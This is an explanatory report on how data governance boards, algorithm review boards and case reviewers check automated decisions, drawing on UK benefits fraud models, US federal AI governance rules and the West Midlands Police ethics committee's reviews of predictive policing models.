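# Data governance boards and human review of automated decisions: what they can catch and where they fail

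## The two kinds of human check on automated decisions

An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that software makes, or that software recommends and a member of staff normally confirms. Banks make such decisions about loans, and governments make them about benefits and visas. These organisations usually rely on review boards and case reviewers to catch mistakes. A review board is a standing group that examines the organisation's data, its models or their results, and it may never open an individual file. A case reviewer checks single decisions, before or after they take effect, and may never learn how the software works.

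### A claim from form to appeal

A hypothetical benefits office scores claims for fraud before it pays them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something very similar when it uses a model to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. An advance supports a new claimant until the first regular payment. The model's entry in the government's public register of algorithmic tools, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, outlines the process, but the department withholds most of the technical detail.

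A claimant enters their date of birth, address, rent and bank account, and the office may add records from other departments. Before the office scores any claims, a review board has to decide which of these records it may use to look for fraud, and whether they are accurate enough for that.

Analysts then build the model by giving a program several years of old claims, each with its outcome. The program finds combinations of characteristics that went with fraud. A review board can also step in at this stage and ask what the model predicts, which fields it uses, and how often it is wrong.

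Once the model is live, it scores each new claim with an estimated probability of fraud, and the office picks a threshold. In DWP's version, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel, staff review the claims that score above the threshold. In the example office, all claims below the threshold go straight to payment.

When a claim scores above the line, a caseworker takes over as the first case reviewer. The caseworker reads the file, may ask for a tenancy agreement, and pays or refuses the claim. Paying a claim that the model marked as high risk is an override, which means a decision, right or wrong, to depart from the system's output. The example office shows its caseworkers the score. To guard against human bias, DWP doesn't show its staff the rating or tell them that a model sent them the request, and it mixes in a control group of other requests. One such bias is automation bias,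 the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. In a December 2025 letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP said its staff had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone.

A refused claimant can object. In the UK that often means asking the department to look again, a step called mandatory reconsideration, and then appealing. The person who handles the objection is also a case reviewer, but works after the decision has taken effect and often has new documents from the claimant. Only people with a grievance object, because a fraudster whose claim was approved has no reason to. Meanwhile, a review board can look at the accumulated results, such as how many claims the model flagged, in which districts, and how those cases ended.

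The caseworker and the appeal officer have different roles in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in running AI systems, distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in the chain of decision from an overseer outside the chain, who monitors it and can intervene. European law has a rule for each role. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which the paper interprets as calling for a person inside the chain. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for effective oversight of high-risk systems. A caseworker who has to click "approve" on every claim, and does so without judgment, is inside the chain but does not oversee it.

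Officials often use the term "automated decision" more narrowly. DWP says its model makes no automated decisions because an employee decides every request the model flags, although the same register entry mentions other requests that are "approved automatically". The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, leans towards the wider usage. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that staff who accept an output mainly because a system produced it have in effect automated the decision, and that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that its decisions are automated.

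### Four kinds of board

Review boards go by many names, and the name is a poor guide to what a board looks at.

A data governance board decides who may use which data and on what terms, and it monitors the data's quality. After the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, the White House budget office required each US federal agency to set up such a body, chaired by its chief data officer (Government Executive, 2019). The Census Bureau calls its own a data governance board. The official guide, *A Playbook in Support of the Federal Data Strategy* (2019), assigns these bodies the tasks of inventorying the agency's data, writing rules on privacy, security, quality and use, and monitoring whether staff follow them. It recommends senior members from finance, law, information technology, privacy and records. The playbook's list of tasks does not require a board to examine how a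 model affects people. In the example office, the board would decide whether fraud analysts may use tax records, but it might never see a fraud score.

An algorithm review board examines the models themselves. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, use the term for an internal committee that oversees how an organisation develops and deploys algorithms, on both technical and social grounds. They interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023. Eight reported such a board, including everyone who worked in health and finance, though none of the boards had that name. These boards draw heavily on banking practice. Banks have long used statistical models to grant and price loans, and in 2011 US regulators issued guidance that people independent of a model's developers should challenge it, as part of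 what is called model risk management. Model risk officers make up the two finance boards that Hadley and colleagues describe.

Ethics committees consider whether an organisation should do something at all. Hospitals began setting them up widely in the 1970s and 1980s to advise on hard cases such as withdrawing life support. In the late 2010s, technology companies and some police forces set up similar committees for data and artificial intelligence.

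Research ethics boards, which Americans call institutional review boards (IRBs), protect people who take part in research. The US Congress required them at federally funded institutions in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In the fraud example, an IRB would be involved if a university ran an experiment on claimants. It would not normally review the live system, because its remit covers only research.

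Boards of any of these types differ in power. An advisory board can only recommend. A deciding board can stop or delay a system.

### Five kinds of error

The most obvious error is a wrong decision in a single case, such as refusing an honest claimant or paying a fraudulent one. Case reviewers are well placed to notice it because they have the file, but claims below the threshold never reach them, so they don't see the frauds that the model missed. A board works from totals and will not normally see individual cases.

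A pattern of wrong decisions against a group can go unnoticed when each decision looks reasonable. DWP looked for such patterns in a fairness assessment of its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The model referred requests from non-UK nationals more often than requests from UK nationals, yet staff rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The department saw this mismatch as a reason to retrain the model. An employee reviewing a single request could not have noticed the mismatch, but a board with access to the totals, or the analysts who report to it, could.

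*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the same model and closed its inquiry after DWP satisfied it that nationality was not a risk factor there. Leaving nationality out of the data does not rule out such a gap, however, because in any model another field may act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

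Both checks can detect some *faulty data or code*. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for thousands of people whom Home Office travel data recorded as having left the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports that the data included passengers who had booked a flight and then cancelled. The data also missed the return of people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border. A board that asks how a dataset is compiled can learn of such errors in advance. A case reviewer sees them one claimant at a time, for example when someone produces a payslip from a British employer, and has to work out that the cases are connected.

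A model can also run as its builders intended and have *a wrong target or purpose*. The example office wants to find fraud, but its old files record only what staff concluded. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past advances, and in its fairness assessment DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee then refused payment. If past caseworkers were too suspicious of some type of claimant, a model trained on their refusals will reproduce that suspicion, and it will still do well on the assessment if today's caseworkers are suspicious of the same claimants. A board can see this problem if its terms of reference let it question the target. Caseworkers can do little about it because they handle the claims the model sends them and have no say in what it predicts, and an appeal concerns only one claimant's entitlement.

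The last kind is *use beyond what the board approved*. For example, staff might start using the advances model to score housing claims, or a manager might let them treat a score meant to prompt a check as a ground for refusal. The board may not hear about these changes, and caseworkers have often never read the terms of its approval.

Whether a change goes beyond what a board approved depends on the approval's wording, as the Child Benefit case illustrates. A cross-government board backed the sharing of travel data after a pilot. The pilot data covered absences over the previous 12 months, and experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of a UK job before HMRC contacted anyone. At full scale, the data covered five years and HMRC had moved the payroll check to the end of the process. According to the National Audit Office, the longer period was consistent with the data-sharing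 agreement. It also said that HMRC had no duty to report the moved check after the pilot, because the board's remit covered the sharing of data, not what HMRC did with the matches afterwards.

### Measuring the errors

There are some standard measures of how often a model errs. To illustrate them with invented figures, suppose the example office receives 10,000 claims, 200 of them fraudulent, and the model sorts them as follows.

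| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 490 honest claims with a flag are false positives. The 40 fraudulent claims without one are false negatives. The other measures are shares:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the thing in question is present. Here it is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%.
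- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags: 160 out of 200, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of other cases that the model leaves alone: 9,310 out of 9,800, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

A model that does not flag 95% of honest claimants still produces flags that are wrong three times out of four, because fraud is rare. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so the 5% of honest claims that are wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of fraudulent claims that are correctly flagged. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,600 correct flags and 400 false ones, raising precision to 80%.

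A false positive from the model becomes a wrong decision only if the caseworker refuses the claim. The same table can describe the whole process, with "refused" in place of "flagged".

Real base rates depend heavily on what one counts. A minister put benefit fraud at 2.2% in an October 2026 answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). DWP's published estimates of this sort are shares of money spent, so the share of claims may differ. In Targeted Case Review, a DWP programme that checks Universal Credit claims with a raised risk of being wrong, staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25 to be incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). That figure includes innocent mistakes. DWP is now testing a model to pick claims for review, though staff still make every decision, according to IBTimes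 UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Precision also depends on the stage at which it is measured. In HMRC's pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated proved ineligible. The figure was 61% among cases where HMRC opened an enquiry, because staff had already dropped the people with evident UK jobs. In the first full rollout, 38% of the matches proved ineligible.

Sensitivity and specificity are harder to measure because both require knowing the truth about claims that nobody flagged. HMRC's percentages cover only people whom the travel data picked out, so they don't measure how many emigrants the data missed. DWP's control group helps because the same staff also review a random sample of requests. The department reports that its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. In the invented table, the corresponding ratio,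 precision divided by base rate, is about 12. DWP's comparison relies on employees' decisions in both groups, so it would not reveal a mistake that employees make consistently.

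## How a review board receives, examines and decides cases

Reviews usually follow a set order. The organisation lists its software, and somebody tells the board about each new system and rates its risk. The developers submit documents, which the board examines at a meeting or in writing. The board then makes a decision, possibly with conditions, and should review the system again when it changes. The example office's fraud model could drop out of the process at any of these steps without the board noticing.

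### Eight boards in practice

Few organisations publish how their boards work. Interviews by Hadley and colleagues provide the first detailed account. The researchers approached 35 people and held 17 interviews, each lasting half an hour to an hour. They chose technical staff over managers because they wanted people with practical experience of the process. Five of the eight boards they found had the power to stop a project or let it continue.

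| Sector | Members | What the board reviews | When it meets | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Depends on risk | Quarterly | Advises only |
| Technology | At least one technical member and one with a background in technology's social effects | Documents | When a release needs it | Advises only |
| Health | One-third from leadership | Everything | When a release needs it | Majority vote |
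| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documents | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Monthly, with other reviews in writing or before a release | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Clinicians | What developers ask it to review | In writing | Advises only |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Everything, in proportion to risk | In writing | Consensus |

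Five boards relied on volunteers, and the other three made membership part of certain jobs. Two interviewees with volunteer boards had more candidates than they needed. Another said members were slow to contribute because the board came second to their main work. Some boards with 12 or more members handed each review to a subcommittee of three or four.

Many universities and hospitals already have a research ethics board, and some writers have proposed giving it this job. None of the interviewees thought that would be enough. Three used such a board, but only alongside the algorithm review. Six explained their doubts. Besides the board's restriction to research, they mentioned that many data projects are exempt from its review, that it is not set up to monitor a system for years after launch, and that staff often resent it as an obstacle. They also called the idea North American and not accepted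 worldwide, but this is the weakest reason, since many other countries have their own research ethics committees.

Hadley and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. Their information about each board also comes from only one employee, who may not have seen the whole process.

### Rules that require a board

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US federal agencies to have two kinds of board. The first is the data governance body, which OMB introduced in a 2019 memo, M-19-23. Agencies had until 30 September 2019 to set one up, according to Federal Times' *The new way data will be managed in federal agencies* (2019). Its members include the chief data officer, an evaluation officer and a statistical official, as Nextgov's *Clock Starts on Naming Leaders, Beginning Work on Evidence Act* (2019) reported. The IBM Center for The Business of Government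 says the body's task is to set and enforce priorities for managing data. The head of the agency remains ultimately responsible for that data, according to the Department of Justice's *Roles and responsibilities under foundations evidence based policymaking act*.

The second kind is an AI governance board. In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) gave the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act 90 days to convene one. A deputy secretary or someone of equal rank chairs the board, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. It must include representatives from the offices responsible for information technology, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights.

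This memo replaced one from the Biden administration but left OMB's more general policies in place. An agency may use an existing body as its AI board. The memo was still in force in August 2026, when the government's personnel office based new guidance on it, the trade news site FedScoop reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

OMB is much vaguer about what an AI board must do. The board exists to "coordinate and govern" the agency's use of AI, but OMB assigns the work on individual systems to specific officials. The chief AI officer sets up the review process, an independent reviewer comments on each risky system, and another official signs to accept the risk. An agency could therefore satisfy the rule with a board that never examines any individual system.

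### Listing the systems

A board can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. OMB requires most agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the list. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of these inventories, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025.

Which AI uses get listed depends heavily on the reporting instructions. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had not greatly changed how it used AI, but had started to include research and development projects that it hadn't reported before. Many of the 425 uses probably existed in 2024 but were not listed.

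Intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories, and the Defense Department doesn't have to list individual uses. Brookings says the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body the Trump administration launched in 2025. Widely used commercial tools now have their own category, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. However, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still requires an individual entry for any high-impact use.

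OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Suppose the example office were a US agency and replaced its fraud model with a formula that refused anyone who had moved house three times in a year. The agency would not have to include the formula on the list, even though it would make automated decisions.

Companies can have the same trouble. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units, each with authority over the AI it built and used. The company had a group-wide charter, but headquarters was still developing a way to check whether the units followed it. The company chose which systems the researchers assessed, giving priority to heavily used or high-risk ones. The assessment focused on systems built in-house,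 so it could not find a tool that one unit had bought on its own.

### Telling the board

The people who want to launch a system often have to notify the board themselves. At Microsoft, reviewers work in a central Office of Responsible AI, which does much of what a review board does elsewhere. Employees must notify the office of any "sensitive use", according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

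Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) sets out three criteria, and a system needs a review if a foreseeable use or misuse meets any of them:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury.
- It could restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

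The example office's fraud model would meet the first criterion because it affects whether people receive benefits. But the criteria depend on what a product team can foresee, so a team won't report a use it hasn't thought of. The clinicians' board in the interview study is in an even weaker position because it sees only what developers bring to it.

A board may also hear of a system too late. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of how public bodies put principles for responsible AI into practice. One covered the ethics board of AuroraAI, a Finnish government programme. The board brought different disciplines together and supported the use of anonymised data, but it had limited influence because it was created late. Several people Hadley and colleagues interviewed wanted their board involved from the planning stage,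 when it is easiest to change what a model predicts or which data it learns from.

### Rating the risk

Three interviewees said that their boards review risky systems more strictly. Developers often supply the facts used to set the risk rating, which determines how much scrutiny a system gets.

Microsoft has automated part of this step for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Employees answer a few factual questions, and a tool directs them to the requirements that apply. Factual answers leave less room for wishful thinking than a team's opinion of how dangerous its own product is. Microsoft has added quality checks on the results, but a wrong answer can still lead to requirements that are too lenient. The rating also affects who does the red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The product's own developers generally do this, but an independent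 internal team does it if Microsoft has designated the system high-risk.

Under OMB's rules, US agencies rate a use of AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Only high-impact uses need the full set of tests, assessments and monitoring. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including decisions on benefit eligibility and the detection of benefit fraud. An agency official can rule that a particular system is not high-impact by documenting the decision and notifying the chief AI officer.

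FedScoop found that officials made that ruling for 110 of the uses in the 2025 inventory. Some agencies also removed the high-impact label from systems around April 2026, when they had to bring such systems into compliance or stop using them. Wholesale relabelling seems unlikely, though. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had classed as risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

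That reason is most tempting when a person confirms the output. Under OMB's memo, an AI use can be rated high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop, OPM reasoned that an official's review is the justification for the decision when the official independently examines the data and logic before adopting the result.

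Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI system's summaries and recommendations about a candidate will obviously influence who gets the job. The objection is strong because OPM's reasoning works only if officials form their own view. An agency that skips the tests because it expects a person to review each case also knows less about the errors that person would have to notice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

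### The documents

OMB requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before launching a high-impact use. The agency must describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, the data and their fitness for that purpose, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. It must also test the system and plan how to reduce the risks.

These are sensible questions, but a board that reads only the answers learns only what the developers know and choose to write. Two of the eight boards in the interview study reviewed only documents. If the example office's analysts wrote that they had trained their model on "confirmed fraud cases", such a board might not discover that "confirmed" meant only that a caseworker had refused the claim.

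The answers are often incomplete. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about how agencies were managing risk. Some of that work may have been unfinished, because agencies began publishing their inventories in January 2026 and had until April to put the practices in place. Complete paperwork does not guarantee that risks are managed well, either. In the studies that Gagua and colleagues reviewed, impact assessments improved transparency and privacy during the design phase, but the gains faded when the systems were being put into practice, as organisations came to value documentation over action.

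Systems bought from vendors are harder to document. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses whose builders Brookings could identify. OMB's rules require an agency that can't see a system's code, model or data to test it from outside. The agency can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. It can find mistakes either way, but it is unlikely to learn which past decisions the tool was trained on. The second method also relies on the vendor to test its own product.

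Seven of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed named vendors and procurement as a challenge, citing the lack of a standard for what vendors should report and uncertainty about who is liable for harm. The Federation of American Scientists found that federal agencies and vendors could struggle to tell when in a purchase the risk assessment should take place. The timing matters because a buyer has the most power to demand documents before it signs the contract.

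### Examination and decision

Much of the examination happens in writing. Four interviewees, all from health and finance, said that members read reports separately and a smaller team meets when necessary. One organisation has developers present every algorithm at a session open to all its data scientists. Another stopped requiring presentations to the board because they were too much work and too hard to schedule. Hadley and colleagues conclude that frequent meetings are not a mark of a successful board. But written review makes it harder to follow up on a vague answer, which is a problem when the documents come from the developers.

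Approval times vary widely. At one finance company, a low-risk model may get approval almost instantly, and a complex one in two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health said a tool for electronic health records may need more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. An almost instant approval can't involve much examination, so nearly all the protection in those cases comes from the risk rating.

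The five deciding boards reach decisions in different ways, as the table shows. One doubtful member can block a system if the vote must be unanimous, but not if a majority is enough. Some boards use scores or minimum requirements to guide their decisions.

An organisation can also give the decision to one person. Four interviewees worked in places where a single official could approve algorithms. They valued the speed and clear responsibility, but worried about overwork, narrow knowledge and conflicts of interest. OMB has chosen this model for federal agencies. It wants risk accepted at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably by an official accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. Such a person knows the programme well but also has a reason to want the system launched. The independent reviewer, who works for the agency but did not help develop the system, must send any concerns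 to this official, though the memo does not oblige the official to act on them.

An advisory board has to persuade the organisation to follow its advice. Six interviewees saw enforcing responsibility as a challenge, especially where the board could not stop a project. Publicity may help such a board, because an organisation that ignores public advice will be expected to explain why. The West Midlands Police ethics committee and NHS England's advisory group on data, which considers requests to use health data, both publish minutes. The boards in the interview study are far more private, and Hadley and colleagues could not print their names.

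### Conditions, pilots and later changes

Some boards in the interview study send a model back for improvement or approve it on conditions, rather than simply approving or rejecting it. Microsoft describes what a review can lead to in its account of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Microsoft treated it as a sensitive use because it can act on a user's behalf. The finished product asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only what the user can access, and it won't evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and generally in June.

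These are concrete safeguards, but Microsoft doesn't say which of them the reviewers asked for and which the product team had already planned. The case is therefore limited evidence of how much the review changed.

Pilots are a common exception to the rules. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. Where possible, the people affected should be able to opt out. Agencies need to test systems in real conditions, but a pilot can still produce decisions that affect people. Nearly 60% of the federal AI uses whose stage Brookings could determine were in a pilot or had not yet reached deployment.

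A successful pilot can also mislead a board about the full system, as when HMRC moved its payroll check after the Child Benefit pilot. A board that relies on a safeguard in a pilot would have to make that safeguard an explicit condition of the launch.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system on the grounds that meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary. These steps at least leave a record that a board or outsider can question.

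OMB requires a new assessment when an agency significantly modifies a system after launch, including when a change to its purpose or setting would make the earlier evaluation misleading. If a US agency began scoring housing claims with a model for benefit advances, the change would probably qualify. Someone still has to recognise and report the change, and the people who made it are the first who can.

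Routine re-review depends less on such reports. Some health and finance organisations track the share of deployed tools that have completed a quarterly or annual monitoring review, but seven of the 17 interviewees named ongoing monitoring as a challenge. Poor records make it harder, because some federal agencies don't give each use a permanent identifier, so a renamed system can look like a new one.

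### What boards count

Microsoft reports that it carried out more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. Over 30% of the sensitive uses involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. The sensitive-use team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter of them arrived in that year.

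The figures show that the programme is busy, but a strict programme and a lenient one could report the same totals. The figures do not include how many systems the reviewers refused, delayed or changed, how long they spent on each, or how many sensitive uses nobody submitted.

Nearly all the interviewees in Hadley and colleagues' study of review boards also struggled to define success. Four reported tracking measures such as the number of reviews, approvals or registered tools, but none could say what number would count as good. One of the two finance boards counted findings that were overdue for a fix. The other measured success by the absence of public failures, so a board that did nothing would count as successful until a failure became public.

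One health board listed the number of issues caught before deployment, which comes closer to measuring how well a board detects problems. But a board that caught ten issues may have missed one or a hundred, and it can't work out its detection rate (the share of issues it notices) without knowing how many it missed.

One interviewee said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to be fired, because companies judge them by measures designed for people who write code.

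## What a board can find in data and models before use

Before anyone uses a system, board members can review the papers they are given and ask where the data came from, what the model actually predicts, whether any field acts as a proxy for something like ethnicity, how often the model is wrong and about whom, and what staff will do with the output. Members can ask all of this without reading any code. Counts of completed reviews give little idea of which problems a board notices.

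One of the fullest public records of a board reviewing data and models before use comes from the West Midlands in England. In 2019 the region's police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the police force, set up a data ethics committee together with the force. The committee is an advisory board of volunteers, many of them academics, that meets every three months. It mostly reviews models built by the force's own data scientists in its Data Analytics Lab. It can advise the force to approve a project, amend it, reject it or come back with more information.

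*A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) counts 18 projects that the committee reviewed between April 2019 and September 2020. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the committee's influence, based on its minutes and briefing papers, observation of two of the lab's tools and interviews with 26 people. Ten of the 26 represented community groups and took no part in the committee's work, and most of them had never heard of it. The interview evidence about the committee's influence therefore comes from ten of its members and six people from the lab and the police.

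Marion Oswald, the lead author of both works, has chaired the committee since it began, and a second researcher on the evaluation was also a member. Colleagues with no direct link to the committee chose the interviewees from the committee and the lab and analysed the interviews. Even so, people assessing their own committee have a reason to judge it favourably, so the evaluation's criticisms are more credible than its praise.

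### Where the data came from

An organisation's records show what its staff did as well as what happened in the world. For example, a record of a police search that found nothing shows little more than that an officer was suspicious of someone. If officers are quicker to suspect one ethnic group, a model that learns from these records will treat members of that group as riskier.

The committee raised this concern about the lab's offender model, which estimates how likely a known offender is to commit a high-harm crime in the next two years. The lab then removed every stop-and-search record without a positive find, as the briefing papers confirm. A police representative told Oswald and colleagues that the model was no less accurate afterwards.

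The change was sensible, but the remaining records have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose officers search one group twice as often as another and find drugs or weapons in the same share of searches. The first group will have twice as many finds per head, even if its members carry drugs or weapons no more often. One police interviewee pointed out that search data can be perfectly accurate and still reflect whom officers chose to stop. A board therefore has to ask how staff came to collect a record, as well as whether the record is correct.

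Leaving data out can also cause problems. The committee advised the lab to build the offender model only from data on people the police had charged. By November 2022 the tool's users were complaining that people they expected to see were missing from it, and the lab wanted to add suspects. The lab argued that the officers who manage offenders already use information about suspects, and that the extra data could help them prevent crime. A committee member replied that this would fundamentally change what "offender" management meant, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2023).

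The argument continued in June 2024, when some members worried about the presumption of innocence and about a large rise in the number of people flagged as high risk. A month later, West Midlands Police (2024) set out plans for a new dashboard that would include suspects unless investigators had ruled them out. The two sides disagreed about how the police should treat people they have not charged, which better data could not have settled. Without the committee's questions, the lab might have made the choice on its own as a technical matter.

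A board also depends on developers to be frank about the quality of their data. In 2019 the committee reviewed a violence-prediction model from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police. The model used records of crimes, custody, intelligence and organised crime groups to predict which people known to the police would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within 24 months. In its *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the NDAS team assured members that it had found "no significant data quality issues or gaps". Earlier in the same note, the team wrote that discussions with data experts had helped it identify data quality issues and ways to deal with them. Both statements can be true if the issues were small or the team had fixed them, but a careful reader would still ask what the issues were.

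### What the target measures

In the best-known case of a wrong target, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex conditions. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019).

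Healthcare costs tend to rise with need because sick people generally use more care. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

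The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. A board that checked only for forbidden fields and poor predictions would have approved it. To find the problem, members would have had to notice that the algorithm predicted cost, while the hospitals wanted to identify patients with the greatest health needs. The developer later worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

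A board can look for this error by asking which column in the data the model predicts, and who filled it in. In the example benefits office, the column records whether a caseworker refused the claim. In the violence model, it recorded whether the police had charged someone with a serious offence involving a gun or knife. Yet the NDAS team described its results as the share of flagged people who "actually committed" such an offence.

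Committing an offence and being charged with one are different things. If the model flags someone who stabs a stranger and is never caught, the prediction would count as a mistake, while flagging an innocent person whom the police wrongly charge would count as a success. Once the model is in use, if officers watch flagged people more closely, they will probably catch and charge more of them, and the model will appear to improve. The committee could have spotted this because both definitions were in the briefing note.

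### Proxies and differences between groups

The NDAS team left ethnicity and gender out of the violence model, along with location, which could have acted as a proxy. The remaining fields included how many offences a person had committed, how often they had been a victim, how often intelligence reports mentioned them, and how closely they were linked to people charged with serious violence. Several of these depend on where officers patrol and whom they watch, so they could still carry some information about ethnicity.

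A board can ask developers to test whether any fields in the data act as proxies for ethnicity. The committee asked about this when the lab presented its offender model. The lab then built a second model to predict each person's ethnicity from the same fields, but the predictions failed. A lab representative told Oswald and colleagues that "provably" nobody could identify a person's ethnicity from the data.

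The test was worth doing, and the lab may not have done it without the committee. But the test could miss a proxy that is too weak to predict an individual's ethnicity and still strong enough to affect a group. In a population of 1,000 people, 200 of whom belong to a minority, some field, such as a mention in an intelligence report, might apply to 12% of the minority (24 people) and 8% of the majority (64 people). The best guess of anyone's ethnicity from this field would always be "majority", so the field would seem useless as a predictor. But a model that flagged everyone with a mention would flag minority people at one and a half times the rate of majority people.

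Checking the model's results directly is safer. Developers can run the model on old cases and report, for each ethnic group, how many people it flags, how many of those flags are right and how many true cases it misses. They need to know people's ethnicity to do this, even if the model never uses it.

The NDAS team planned a weaker check, comparing the characteristics of the people the model flagged with those of the general population. That would show whether the model flagged one group more often, but not whether its flags were wrong more often for that group. The outcome a model is built to predict also limits what any of these comparisons can show. If the police charge people from one group too readily, a model that predicts charges will seem to be right about them.

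Some fields are almost impossible to check by reading a list. The first version of the offender model drew on free text in police logs. The lab used latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur together into "topics". The model used figures such as the probability that a log was about a certain topic. The committee asked about this in April 2019, and the lab brought a list of fields to the next meeting. Thirteen of them had labels such as "topic1_max_value". Members could not tell from these labels whether a topic was about knives, a neighbourhood or a family. The lab seems to have dropped these fields when it rebuilt the model.

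### The planned use

A prediction can be harmless or harmful depending on how people use it. In July 2020 the lab showed the committee an early plan to forecast where knife crime would happen over the next four weeks, in areas of just over a square kilometre. A member asked whether the police would use the forecasts to justify section 60 authorisations, which let officers search people in an area without suspecting them individually. The officers present talked mostly about prevention and patrols. The committee wasn't satisfied and voted unanimously to ask for more information about bias in the data and what the police would do in the forecast locations (minutes in West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee*, 2020).

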